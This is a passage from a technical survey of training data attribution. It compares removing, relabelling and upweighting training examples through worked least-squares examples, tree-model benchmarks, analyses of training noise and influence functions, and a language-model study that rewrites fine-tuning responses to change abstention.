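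Seekr's *Training data attribution*, the documentation of a commercial service, recommends the feature for finding the training examples behind unexpected or incorrect responses. The service filters out irrelevant examples and rates the influence of the rest as high, medium or low. These ratings can help a developer decide which examples to read first, but not whether to delete an example, relabel it or add more like it.

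## Do the three actions pick out the same examples?

Removal, label change and upweighting often pick out different training examples, so a tool that offers only one of these actions can miss examples that the others would find. The three can disagree even when the model is small enough to compute every effect exactly, so estimation error and training noise cannot explain the disagreement there.

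### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number x and each label is +1 or −1. The model multiplies x by its only parameter, θ, and predicts +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. It is trained on five examples, two of them identical.

| Example | x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A (two copies) | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | +1 |
| D | 5 | −1 |

Training by least squares chooses the θ that minimises the total squared difference between the outputs θx and the labels. The solution is

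θ = (sum of x × label) / (sum of x²) = −7/35 = −0.2

Suppose a test input has x = 1 and true label +1, but the model outputs −0.2 and so predicts −1. θ has to rise above zero to correct the error. The loss on the test input falls as θ rises towards 1, so ranking the examples by loss or by output gives the same order.

Each action changes the two sums in a simple way. For instance:

- Removing B takes −2 out of the numerator and 4 out of the denominator, which leaves −5/31, or −0.161.
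- Changing D's label turns −5 into +5 in the numerator, which gives 3/35, or +0.086.
- Upweighting C tenfold is the same as adding nine more copies of it, which gives 11/71, or +0.155.

The table shows the new output for the test input after every possible change to a single example.

| Changed example | Removal | Label change | Tenfold upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of A | −0.176 | −0.143 | −0.364 |
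| B | −0.161 | −0.086 | −0.352 |
| C | −0.290 | −0.314 | +0.155 |
| D | −0.200 | +0.086 | −0.200 |

The most helpful example is B under removal, D under label change and C under upweighting. Removing B does not correct the error, but relabelling D or upweighting C does.

### Why the answers differ

The model fits D exactly, since −0.2 × 5 is −1. The other four examples give θ = −0.2 on their own, so removing D or counting it ten times doesn't change θ. But flipping D's label changes θ more than flipping any other label, because a flip moves θ by 2x/35 and D has by far the largest x. D is therefore irrelevant by a removal score and the most relevant example by a label-change score, and both scores are correct.

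D's removal score of zero also doesn't show that D matters when several examples are removed together. Correcting the error by removal takes at least three deletions. Deleting D, B and one copy of A is enough, and leaves θ at +0.2. Every set of deletions that corrects the error must include D, because the numerator stays negative as long as D is in the data.

Relabelling D corrects the error, but nothing in the data suggests that D's label is wrong. The only visible conflict is between B and C, which have the same x but opposite labels, so someone checking the labels would have more reason to start with those two.

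C is the only training example with the test input's true label. Removing or relabelling it makes the error worse, so it ranks last for both of those actions and first for upweighting. Because the best candidates for removal and for upweighting are at opposite ends of a ranking, comparing the two rankings requires reversing one of them.

The reversed removal ranking is C, D, A, B, but the actual upweighting ranking is C, D, B, A. The influence function doesn't predict that A and B swap places because its estimate is proportional to the added weight. It predicts that upweighting tenfold would lower θ by 0.206 for A and 0.309 for B, but the actual decreases are 0.164 and 0.152. For C it predicts a rise of 0.72, about twice the actual rise of 0.355. The estimates are further off for B and C because they have four times A's leverage.

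Even the true order of A and B depends on the upweighting factor. Upweighting B does more harm until the factor reaches eight, after which upweighting A does more. A developer who chooses ten instead of five therefore gets a different ranking for reasons unrelated to the error.

Statisticians faced a similar problem when they looked for outliers in regression data. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe several early methods based on the assumption that a faulty observation had shifted by some amount. These methods therefore picked the observation with the largest residual, the gap between the recorded value and the model's output. Cook and Weisberg later proved that if the faulty observation instead has a larger variance than the rest, the most likely outlier may not be the one with the largest residual. In the worked example, C has the largest residual, but deleting it as an outlier would make the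 error worse.

### Tests on gradient-boosted trees

The worked example shows that the three actions can pick out different training examples, but not how much this matters for real data. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) tested attribution methods by removing, relabelling and correcting training examples. They expected that the examples with the largest effect when removed might not have the largest effect when relabelled.

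A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree checks a few conditions on the input, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds some threshold, and the results lead to a leaf that adds a fixed number to the prediction. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error. These models usually do better than neural networks on tabular data, which is common in industry.

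Brophy and colleagues used 22 datasets and four software packages, and compared eight methods:

- Leave-one-out retrains the model without each example in turn.
- SubSample is Feldman and Zhang's method of training many models on random subsets.
- LeafRefit keeps the questions in the trees fixed and recomputes only the numbers in the leaves without the example.
- LeafInfluence adapts the influence function to trees, and LeafInfSP is a faster, rougher version of it.
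- BoostIn adapts TracIn and adds up an example's effect on the test loss tree by tree.
- TreeSim measures how often the trees sort two examples into the same leaves, and counts the result as positive if their labels match and negative if they do not.
- TREX combines a similar measure with a weight for each training example, which it takes from a simpler stand-in model.

In two of the tests, Brophy and colleagues examined one test input at a time. Each method ranked the training examples by how much they helped the model with that input. One test removed the top 0.1% to 2% of the training examples, and the other changed their labels. In two-class data, the new label was the opposite of the model's prediction for the test input. They then retrained the model and measured how much the loss on the test input rose, for 100 test inputs per dataset. For the label test, they adapted most methods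 to score both the removal of the old example and the addition of the relabelled one.

The other three tests used many test inputs at once. Brophy and colleagues added up each training example's scores over a tenth of the test set and measured the results on the rest. In one test they removed up to half of the training data, and in another they gave the same examples random labels. In the last test they first flipped 40% of the training labels, then counted how many of the flipped examples each method ranked among the most harmful.

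The table shows the methods with the best average ranks on the 13 smaller datasets. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were too slow for the others.

| Change to the training data | Test inputs | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | One | LeafRefit, then BoostIn and LeafInfluence |
| Label change | One | LeafRefit, then LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim |
| Removal | Many | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |
| Random labels | Many | BoostIn |
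| Correction of flipped labels | Many | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |

The same method did best for both actions when there was one test input, and BoostIn was best or joint best in all three tests with many inputs. A developer choosing a method for tree models therefore doesn't need to know in advance which of these changes to make.

Below first place, the ranking of the methods depended on the action. SubSample did well at choosing examples to remove, but in the label test it ranked clearly below BoostIn, which ranked below the similarity-based methods TREX and TreeSim. LeafInfSP was among the best for removal over many test inputs but did noticeably worse when the same examples received random labels instead.

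TREX and TreeSim did well in the label test, which is consistent with the worked example. How well the model already fits an example affects its removal score but not the effect of flipping its label. The effect of a flip therefore depends mainly on how closely the example is connected to the test input, which is almost all that TreeSim measures. Brophy and colleagues describe no special version of either method for label changes, so both apparently used the same ranking for relabelling as for removal.

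These tests rank methods, and two methods can do equally well while picking different examples. Brophy and colleagues also did not report whether a single method would list the same examples for removal and for label change. In four of the five tests, they deliberately made the model worse by removing or relabelling examples that helped it. In the other test, which used flipped labels, they looked for examples that contributed to errors, which are the ones a developer investigating an error needs to find.

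### The best single example and the best group

Leave-one-out did poorly throughout. In the removal test with single test inputs, it was only slightly better than choosing examples at random. This is surprising because the method measures the effect of removal exactly.

Brophy and colleagues deleted examples one at a time. Deleting the first example on the leave-one-out list raised the test loss more than deleting the first example on any other list they compared. But deleting that list's top two examples raised the loss less, on average, than deleting only the first. Making a new list after every deletion helped leave-one-out, LeafRefit and BoostIn, though leave-one-out still fell behind the other two as the deletions continued.

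This happens because removing one training example can change a split near the top of a tree and so alter many predictions. Leave-one-out includes this effect, which is real but specific to that deletion. A second deletion may change the splits again, and the two effects can cancel. LeafRefit ignores changes to the splits and favours examples that end up in the same leaves as the test input. The effects of these examples add up better when several are removed.

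The number of examples a developer wants to change matters as well as the action. Leave-one-out gives the right answer by definition for a single deletion, but the ten highest leave-one-out scores may be a poor guide to which group of ten to change, even if removal is the right action. A group of ten was the most popular choice among the developers surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Direct comparisons of rankings

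No published study seems to compare the top examples under all three actions on real data. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the training examples separately for each action, so their retraining runs could be used to make this comparison for the birds and the loans, but they analysed which rankings developers preferred, not how much the rankings overlapped. Luo and colleagues deleted, upweighted and rewrote the same examples for four language models and found strong, consistent effects only for rewriting. Because they used one list of examples for all three actions, their results don't show whether each action would pick out the same ones.

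Li and colleagues compared removal with upweighting. They trained the simple clothing-image classifier from their comparison of metrics on 20,000 images, then computed the exact effects of removing and of upweighting each of 1,000 candidates. They reversed signs where necessary so that the two rankings would match if the actions agreed. The table shows how closely the rankings matched. The factors below are based on the weight they report adding to each image's loss and on the assumption that they averaged the loss over the training set.

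| Upweighting factor | Kendall's tau with removal | Images shared by the two top fifties |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.98 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 45 |
| 21 | 0.91 | 40 |
| 201 | 0.84 | 34 |
| 2,001 | 0.77 | 30 |

Nguyen and colleagues' tool uses a factor of ten, which would fall between the second and third rows. At that factor, the two top-50 lists would share between 40 and 45 images. For this model, a developer who looks at both ends of a removal ranking would see most of the images that upweighting would pick out.

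At a factor of 21, the two rankings are very similar overall as measured by tau, but a fifth of the top fifty images differ. We would expect this if the images with the largest effects are also the most unusual, because high leverage changes the effect of upweighting most. By contrast, when Li and colleagues ranked images by loss and by margin, the two top fifties shared about 47 images even though the tau was only 0.75. A developer who reads only the top of the list may therefore need to think harder about which action to use than about whether to use loss or margin.

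The signs of the scores, which show whether an image raised or lowered the test loss, agreed less well than their order. Even at the smallest factor, removal and upweighting gave the same sign for only 78% of the images. Two sets of scores can have nearly the same order but different signs if all the scores in one set are shifted by a similar amount. In that case, a score close to zero is weak evidence about whether an image contributed to an error.

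Li and colleagues also tested a small neural network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The rankings for removal and upweighting were unrelated, with taus of −0.05 and 0.06 for the two factors reported. Another of their results casts doubt on using this as evidence that the choice of action matters more for networks. After they aligned the signs, the two actions agreed on the direction of the effect for only 5% to 11% of the photographs, whereas unrelated scores would agree about half the time. Removing a photograph and upweighting it must therefore have moved the test loss in the same direction in most cases.

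That would happen if the network had not finished training. Li and colleagues computed these effects by training the network a little further, which can change the test loss whatever one does to a single photograph. The unrelated rankings may mostly reflect the extra training.

None of these comparisons includes label change. In Yang, Xu and Yu's experiment with flipped loan labels, the flipped labels were much rarer among the examples picked for relabelling than among those picked for removal, which is indirect evidence that the two actions pick out different examples.

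### When the choice of action matters

For least squares, one can state exactly when the rankings agree. Let c be the amount by which the test output changes when a training example's label rises by one, so c measures how strongly the two are connected. Let y be the training example's label (+1 or −1), r its residual (the label minus the model's output) and h its leverage. The test output then changes by

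- −c · r / (1 − h) if the example is left out
- −2c · y if its label flips
- 9c · r / (1 + 9h) if it counts ten times

The table compares four invented training examples that are equally connected to the test input. It gives the size of each effect, not its direction, with c set to 1.

| Training example | r | h | Removal | Label change | Tenfold upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fitted well | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
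| Ordinary, fitted badly | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 8.26 |
| Unusual, fitted well | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Unusual, fitted badly | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.64 |

Removal and upweighting rank examples in nearly opposite orders when no example has high leverage. If every leverage is below 0.01, two examples can break this pattern only if their removal effects differ by less than about 10%. If leverages go up to 0.25, two examples can break it even when one removal effect is four times the other. The leverages in a least-squares model add up to its number of parameters, so the average is low when there are many more examples than parameters. A model with 20 parameters and 20,000 training examples has an average leverage of 0.001, and for most of its examples it makes little difference whether we use removal or upweighting.

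Removal and label change pick out the same examples when the model fits all the examples about equally well and none has high leverage. The same holds for the estimated effects in two-class logistic regression, where the two scores differ only by a factor that depends on the probability the model gives to the example's own label. With more classes, the effect of a label change also depends on the new label. For example, relabelling a wren as a sparrow could affect the error on a misclassified sparrow much more than relabelling it as a robin.

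The choice of action determines whether an unusual example that the model fits well counts as important. In the table, removing such an example, like a strange photograph that a network has memorised, has ten times the effect of upweighting it. The choice matters just as much for well-fitted examples with near-duplicates, where removal and upweighting both have almost no effect and only a label change has a large one. Neural networks often memorise unusual examples and fit the rest closely, so the three actions' rankings should differ more for them than for simple models.

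The examples a developer finds also depend on which end of the ranking they read. A tool that shows only the ten most promising removals would leave out the frontal sparrows that the developer might want to upweight, even if its scores were exact.

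## Can the effect of a few examples be told from training noise?

Two training runs on the same data usually give different neural networks. For example, one run on the 300 bird photographs might give the misclassified sparrow a loss of 1.35, and the next a loss of 1.88. If the developer then deletes a photograph, retrains once and gets a loss of 1.40, the deletion may not have caused the change. The loan model largely avoids this problem because a logistic regression normally has a single best solution that every completed run reaches.

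### Testing a change against the noise

To separate the photograph's effect from the noise, the developer can train several models with the photograph and several without it. The table shows invented results for photograph 17. Each row gives the results for one random seed, a number that fixes the starting values and the data order.

| Seed | Loss with photograph 17 | Loss without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
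| 1 | 1.61 | 1.40 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.09 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.71 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.18 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.62 | −0.09 |

The mean loss falls from 1.61 to 1.40, a difference of −0.21. The standard error measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance. With m runs of each kind, and variances v₁ and v₂ for the losses in the two columns, it is

√((v₁ + v₂) / m)

The variances are 0.041 and 0.072, so the standard error is 0.15, and the difference is 1.4 times the standard error. A t-test converts this ratio into a p-value of 0.20. If the photograph had no effect on average, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

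Comparing the runs seed by seed gives a much clearer result, because much of the noise comes from the seed and cancels within each row. The changes in the last column vary far less than the losses do, so their mean has a standard error of only 0.04 and a p-value of 0.006. Comparing by seed helps less when a small early difference grows during training until two runs with the same seed have little in common.

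Without such pairing, the developer would need about 21 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of −0.21, and four times as many for an effect half that size. It also helps to check whether the error recurs with other seeds. If most of the resulting models classify the sparrow correctly, noise may explain the error better than any photograph does.

Testing all 300 photographs at a threshold of 0.05 would also let about 15 pass by chance, and about half of those would seem to reduce the error. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues' survey tool used this threshold. It also retrained only once for each altered photograph, so its test could use different checkpoints from a run but not different seeds.

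### How often removing one example stands out

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. They call their approach Bayesian because it treats a trained model as one draw from the distribution of models that the same data could produce.

One dataset had 150 training images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. A small network was trained ten times on the full dataset and ten times on each version with one image left out, and the models from the last five passes through the data were kept from each run. This gave 50 models with each image and 50 without it. In some experiments the runs had different starting values, and in others only the order of the data varied. The table shows the p-values for leave-one-out retraining, averaged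 over all pairs of images.

| Network | Training images | What varied | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 150 digits | Starting values | 0.331 |
| Small network | 150 digits | Data order | 0.025 |
| Small network | 500 photographs | Starting values | 0.692 |
| Small network | 500 photographs | Data order | 0.487 or 0.623 (the paper gives both) |
| Small network | 60,000 digits | Starting values | 0.761 |
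| Vision transformer | 150 digits | Data order | 0.786 |
| Vision transformer | 500 photographs | Data order | 0.777 |

Removing a single image rarely had an effect that could be distinguished from training noise. The mean p-value of 0.692 implies that at most 32% of the pairs had a p-value below 0.05. For the vision transformer, a larger kind of image network, almost no pairs did. The exception was the small network trained on 150 digits from fixed starting values, where almost every removal had a consistent effect.

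The bird classifier also starts from largely fixed values, because its ResNet18 was pretrained on other photographs. Pretraining alone does not make its scores reliable, since the vision transformer was also pretrained and gave the noisiest results.

The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than for counting real effects. Nguyen, Seo and Oh compared each of the 50 models in one set of runs with each of the 50 in the other. They treated the 2,500 differences as independent, which understates the noise, but they also ignored the starting values that the two sets shared, and this overstates it. If removal never had an effect, the p-values from an accurate test would average about 0.5, and several of the mean p-values are well above that.

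A score that hardly varies between runs may still be unreliable. One method compares only the directions of the training and test gradients. On the 150 digits with varying starting values, its scores were consistent between runs (mean p-value 0.003), although the effects of actual removal were not (mean p-value 0.331).

### Why influence estimates disagree with retraining

Few developers can train a model hundreds of times, so they would normally rely on an estimate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence-function estimates with the results of retraining for networks of different sizes. For the MNIST digit with the highest loss, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters, but only 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet50.

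The accuracy also depended on the test input. In LeNet, another small network, the correlation was 0.83 for the digit with the highest loss and 0.28 for one with a median loss. Most of the other networks showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging for developers who study errors. In a tiny network trained on flower measurements, leaving out the penalty on large parameters reduced the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

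These comparisons continued training from the finished model, so different starting values cannot explain the poor results, but the retraining could still be noisy. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. When Basu, Pope and Feizi trained the ImageNet model for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Even an accurate estimate of one image's effect could not have predicted that change.

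Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the earlier experiments and the measures used to validate the estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They traced most of the disagreement to three differences from ordinary retraining:

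- Influence functions start from the trained model, whereas retraining starts from random values.
- Damping, the constant added to the Hessian, keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining can change the model in ways unrelated to the removed example.

The linear extrapolation and the approximate inversion of the Hessian contributed much less. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a constrained form of removal. Let θₛ be the trained parameters, and let Dᵢ measure how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its output under θₛ. Constrained removal of z finds the θ that minimises

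(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term keeps the model's outputs close to those at θₛ, and the last keeps its parameters close to θₛ. Both terms are already at their minimum at θₛ, so only the middle term, which favours a higher loss on z, moves the model. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three versions of removal on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Constrained removal |
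|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 training examples, one at a time. With 20 pairs of unrelated values, a correlation beyond ±0.44 occurs about one time in twenty, so the differences within the first two columns mean little. The correlations in the last column are much too high to be chance, so the estimates predict constrained removal well.

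Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) interpret the poor correlations differently in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, arguing that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of models, so even a perfect estimate would correlate poorly with results from a few retrained models.

Averaging over many runs should separate the effect of a few examples from training noise, but the results so far are mixed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh found no correlation between influence estimates and leave-one-out effects even after averaging over 50 models. Those averages were still noisy, and the correlation rose but remained weak when they kept only the pairs with a clear effect. Noise therefore probably explains some of the disagreement but not all of it.

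### Why group effects are not sums

Changing several examples at once can make an effect easier to detect. Suppose ten photographs each change the loss by −0.02 and their effects add up. With the noise in the invented sparrow runs and no pairing, detecting the effect of one photograph would take about 2,200 runs of each kind, but detecting the combined effect of all ten would take about 23. Developers in the survey also preferred groups of examples.

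However, group effects often don't add up. In the least-squares model from the previous section, leaving out an example with residual r and leverage h changes the test output by −c·r/(1 − h), where c measures its connection to the test input. Leaving out k identical copies changes it by

−k · c · r / (1 − k·h)

With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09 each, the effects of removing each copy on its own add up to −11 times c·r, but removing all ten together gives −100 times c·r. When only one copy is removed, the other nine limit how much the model changes.

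Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a similar formula for two-class linear classifiers. To test how much such effects matter in practice, they formed 1,700 groups on each of five datasets, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Many groups consisted of examples chosen for their similarity. They compared the sum of each group's influence estimates with the effect of removing the group and retraining a logistic regression.

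The totals were often far from the actual effects but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. For groups of examples written by the same crowdworker in a language dataset, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. The totals were usually too small, but not reliably so for groups whose removal lowered the test loss, which are the groups a developer looks for when investigating an error. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the estimated and approximate actual effects had opposite signs.

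Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a term to the influence estimate for the interactions between examples in a group. When they removed half of the MNIST images from a logistic regression's training set, the added term improved the estimate's correlation with retraining by over 55%. For groups of images from the same class, the improvement was at least 15% at every group size. In a small neural network, the estimate did not correlate significantly with retraining, with or without the term.

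In a test on artificial data, Basu, You and Feizi used their second-order estimate to search directly for influential groups of examples. The groups they found had a higher estimated influence than groups made up of the examples with the most individual influence, especially when the groups were large.

Tools that rank examples one at a time and then display a group, as the survey tool did, can therefore miss better groups. The ranking also favours examples whose scores were raised by noise. Suppose noise gives individual scores a standard deviation of 0.10 and none of the 300 photographs has any real effect. The top ten would still have an average apparent improvement of about 0.22 each, and their total of 2.2 would exceed the sparrow's loss of 1.61. Testing the group by retraining with several new seeds would reveal this, but a single run might not.

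### Are label changes and upweighting easier to detect?

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so stronger actions can need much less computation. If a network behaved like the simple models in earlier sections, a label flip with five times the effect of removal would need 1/25 as many runs, and tenfold upweighting with nine times the effect would need 1/81 as many.

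These results are calculated from the formulas, not measured, and they assume that the noise stays the same. Upweighting might increase the noise, because a photograph with ten times the weight dominates its batch, so the result could depend more on when that batch comes up. In a network that already fits all its data, upweighting may have almost no effect to detect.

In a loosely related experiment, Nguyen, Seo and Oh gave a finished model one extra training step on a single example and tested whether the change in test loss was consistent across models. With varying starting values, the mean p-value was 0.254 on the 150 digits and 0.438 on the 500 photographs, compared with 0.331 and 0.692 for removal. This supports the calculation only weakly, because one extra step involves no retraining and is a much smaller intervention than tenfold upweighting throughout training.

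Stronger actions also move the model further from the one the developer is debugging. A false new label can consistently affect the prediction even though it played no part in the original error. A low p-value therefore shows that the change affects the prediction, not that the old label was wrong or that the photograph had too little weight.

### Newer estimators

Some recent methods deal with the noise directly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models, in four steps:

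1. Train several models on the full data with different seeds.
2. For each model, calculate how a slightly lower weight for the example would have changed every training step, and so the final parameters. This calculation is called unrolled differentiation.
3. Use the result to predict the parameters that each run would have reached without the example.
4. Compare the original models with the predicted ones.

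Each prediction keeps the seed of its original model, which cancels much of the noise, as in the paired test. The method also avoids a new set of training runs for every example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested it on a network that predicts the strength of concrete, removing part of the training data and retraining. The retrained models were closer to the predicted models than to the originals, both in their mean output and in their overall distribution.

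The whole distribution of outputs across training runs can also reveal influential examples that the mean would miss. In a simple regression with one input, removing one training example shifted the mean output most, while removing another barely shifted the mean but made the outputs vary much more between runs. An example that affects the variation in this way could determine whether an error appears in every run or only in some.

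Unrolled differentiation takes a lot of computation for long training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its results approach those of influence functions as training continues, even when the loss has many minima. Late in training on the concrete data, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90%, though this doesn't show how well either method predicts the effect of retraining.

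Influence functions still need the Hessian, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) aims to avoid. A Bayesian view of training suggests how one can do this. Suppose the probability of ending up with parameters θ is proportional to e^(−βR(θ)), where R is the average training loss and a larger β concentrates the models more closely around its lowest values. For a small change in weight, the mean test loss then changes at a rate that depends only on how the two losses vary together. Extrapolating to removal gives

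change in mean test loss ≈ (β/n) · Cov(loss on z, loss on t)

Cov is the covariance over models drawn from this distribution. It is positive if models that do badly on the training example z also tend to do badly on the test input t, which suggests that removing z would increase the error. One can estimate it by sampling many models and recording both losses, without calculating second derivatives. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the assumed distribution, which ordinary training may not follow.

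*MAGIC* (2025) uses unrolled differentiation to predict the outcome of a particular training run very closely. Its main test removes random parts of the training data, retrains the model and measures the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The correlation was close to 1.0 when a small share of the data was removed, such as 1%, while earlier methods often scored below 0.4. It fell when 20% was removed, because the prediction is linear and the true effect is not.

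The effect of removing random examples is easier to predict than the effect of removing a group chosen for its high scores, because the examples in such a group may be closely related. Even an exact prediction for one run does not show whether the same photograph would matter with another seed. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed would have to repeat the calculation for several runs and check that the effect persists.

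## Does changing the selected examples repair the model?

Accurate scores do not guarantee a better model. A score predicts how one metric will change at one or a few test inputs, while the developer wants fewer errors on new inputs. To find out whether a repair works, the developer has to change the data, retrain the model and test it.

### A fair test of a repair

Suppose the developer deletes the ten photographs with the best removal scores and retrains the bird classifier, which now classifies the sparrow correctly. This is weak evidence for the scores, because deleting any ten photographs might have had the same result, or the new model may predict "sparrow" so often that it now gets wrens wrong.

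A fair test compares the effect of changing the selected examples with the effect of making the same change to random ones. This comparison matters most when the change itself teaches the model something. If a developer replaces 1,600 responses in a language model's training data with refusals, the model will probably refuse more often whichever responses they chose. Because training is noisy, both changes need several runs.

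The developer should also test the model on other images of sparrows on fences to see whether the repair works for similar errors, and on images of all ten species to see whether it made the model less accurate elsewhere.

The repaired model must be tested on photographs that were not used in the repair. This rules out the photographs used to compute the scores and any that the developer used to decide how many examples to delete or when to stop training. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs that have no effect, and the test set is so small that each measured accuracy is off by about two percentage points, independently of the others. The best of the 20 will seem to gain about 3.7 points, and the gain will disappear on new photographs.

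### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues ran a test that meets most of these conditions. They fine-tuned four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples, each an instruction with a response. The behaviour they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. For each model they did the following:

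1. They collected 300 questions, nearly all unanswerable, and wrote a short abstaining answer to each. The metric was the average log-probability that the model gave to these answers.
2. They used an influence function to estimate how extra weight on each training example would change the metric.
3. They took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking. They call an example "helpful" if extra weight should increase abstention and "harmful" if it should reduce it.
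4. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses with stock refusals.
5. They retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, and made the same changes to random examples.
6. They tested the models on up to 1,800 other questions, with another language model judging which answers counted as abstentions.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did better than the same change to random examples, and some effects were the opposite of what was expected. For example, deleting helpful examples sometimes strengthened abstention instead of weakening it. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, did not produce a consistent pattern either.

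Rewriting worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after training on rewritten responses that abstain.

| Model | No change | Random examples | Helpful examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

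Rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons, though for the harmful examples in Gemma3-4B the gap was under two points and could easily be due to chance. The effects lasted through training and grew with the number of rewritten examples. When the new responses were agreements to comply instead of abstentions, the models abstained less. Luo and colleagues found the same contrast between rewriting examples and changing their weight for safety refusals, and in their study rewriting also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

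A model can abstain more often without getting better at telling which questions it can answer. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the harmful examples lowered the share of justified abstentions from 77% to 68%. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that for every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, the model correctly abstained on about 16 more questions, but also abstained on about 16 more that it should have answered. Its overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Across the four models, rewriting the selected examples changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

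Luo and colleagues emphasise that F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions caught with the share of abstentions that are justified, was higher in every case than after random rewriting. This counts as a repair if the developer considers a confident answer to an unanswerable question worse than a needless refusal, but the total number of mistakes stays about the same.

The change was fairly specific. Abstention rose most on the two kinds of question that made up most of the 300 targets, those with no known answer and those based on a false premise. It rose much less on questions that were subjective or lacked context. On general tests, OLMo2-1B lost the most accuracy in school mathematics, where it fell from 38.7% to 36.2%. Rewriting randomly chosen examples caused a similar loss, so the stock responses probably caused the drop, rather than the choice of examples.

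Using one data order makes the runs easier to compare, but it leaves open how much the results would vary with another order.

### Why rewriting does not test the influence estimate

Rewriting extends label change to generated text. The instruction corresponds to the picture, and the response to the label. A bird photograph has only nine possible new labels, but a new response can be any text, so the developer has to decide what a good response would be.

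The label-change formula still applies, with z′ as the example with its new response. After choosing their examples, Luo and colleagues calculated a version of this estimate by replacing only the gradient of the old response with that of the new one, keeping the trained model and the Hessian approximation fixed. The scores shifted towards more abstention for all groups, and the scores of the harmful examples changed sign. This agrees with the results of retraining.

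However, Luo and colleagues had chosen the examples by a different score, which estimates the effect of giving the original response slightly more weight. Rewriting removes that response, so its success cannot confirm the estimate. They acknowledge this and use the score only to decide where to intervene. The results support their caution, because rewriting helpful and harmful examples moved abstention in the same direction, and ranking examples by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, worked about as well as the original ranking.

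Many of the selected examples involve questions that the model cannot or should not answer. One helpful example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original response is a refusal. One harmful example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response compares them anyway.

The subject of the examples alone does not explain the whole effect. Luo and colleagues also picked examples by how strongly the model's internal signals marked them as unanswerable. Rewriting these as abstentions had much less effect, probably because many of the responses already abstained. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by influence score also produced larger and more lasting effects than seven other methods, including random choice, the loss and TRAK, another attribution method. The comparison did not include a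 natural alternative, which is to ask a language model to find training examples that answer unanswerable questions.

The weak effects of deletion don't cleanly test the estimate either. The estimate is for a very small change in weight, and deleting 1,600 examples at once is a much larger change. The estimate also used the probability of a prepared answer as its metric, whereas the test counted abstentions in the model's own answers. Deletion could change that probability as predicted without changing the number of abstentions.

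### Other negative results for language models

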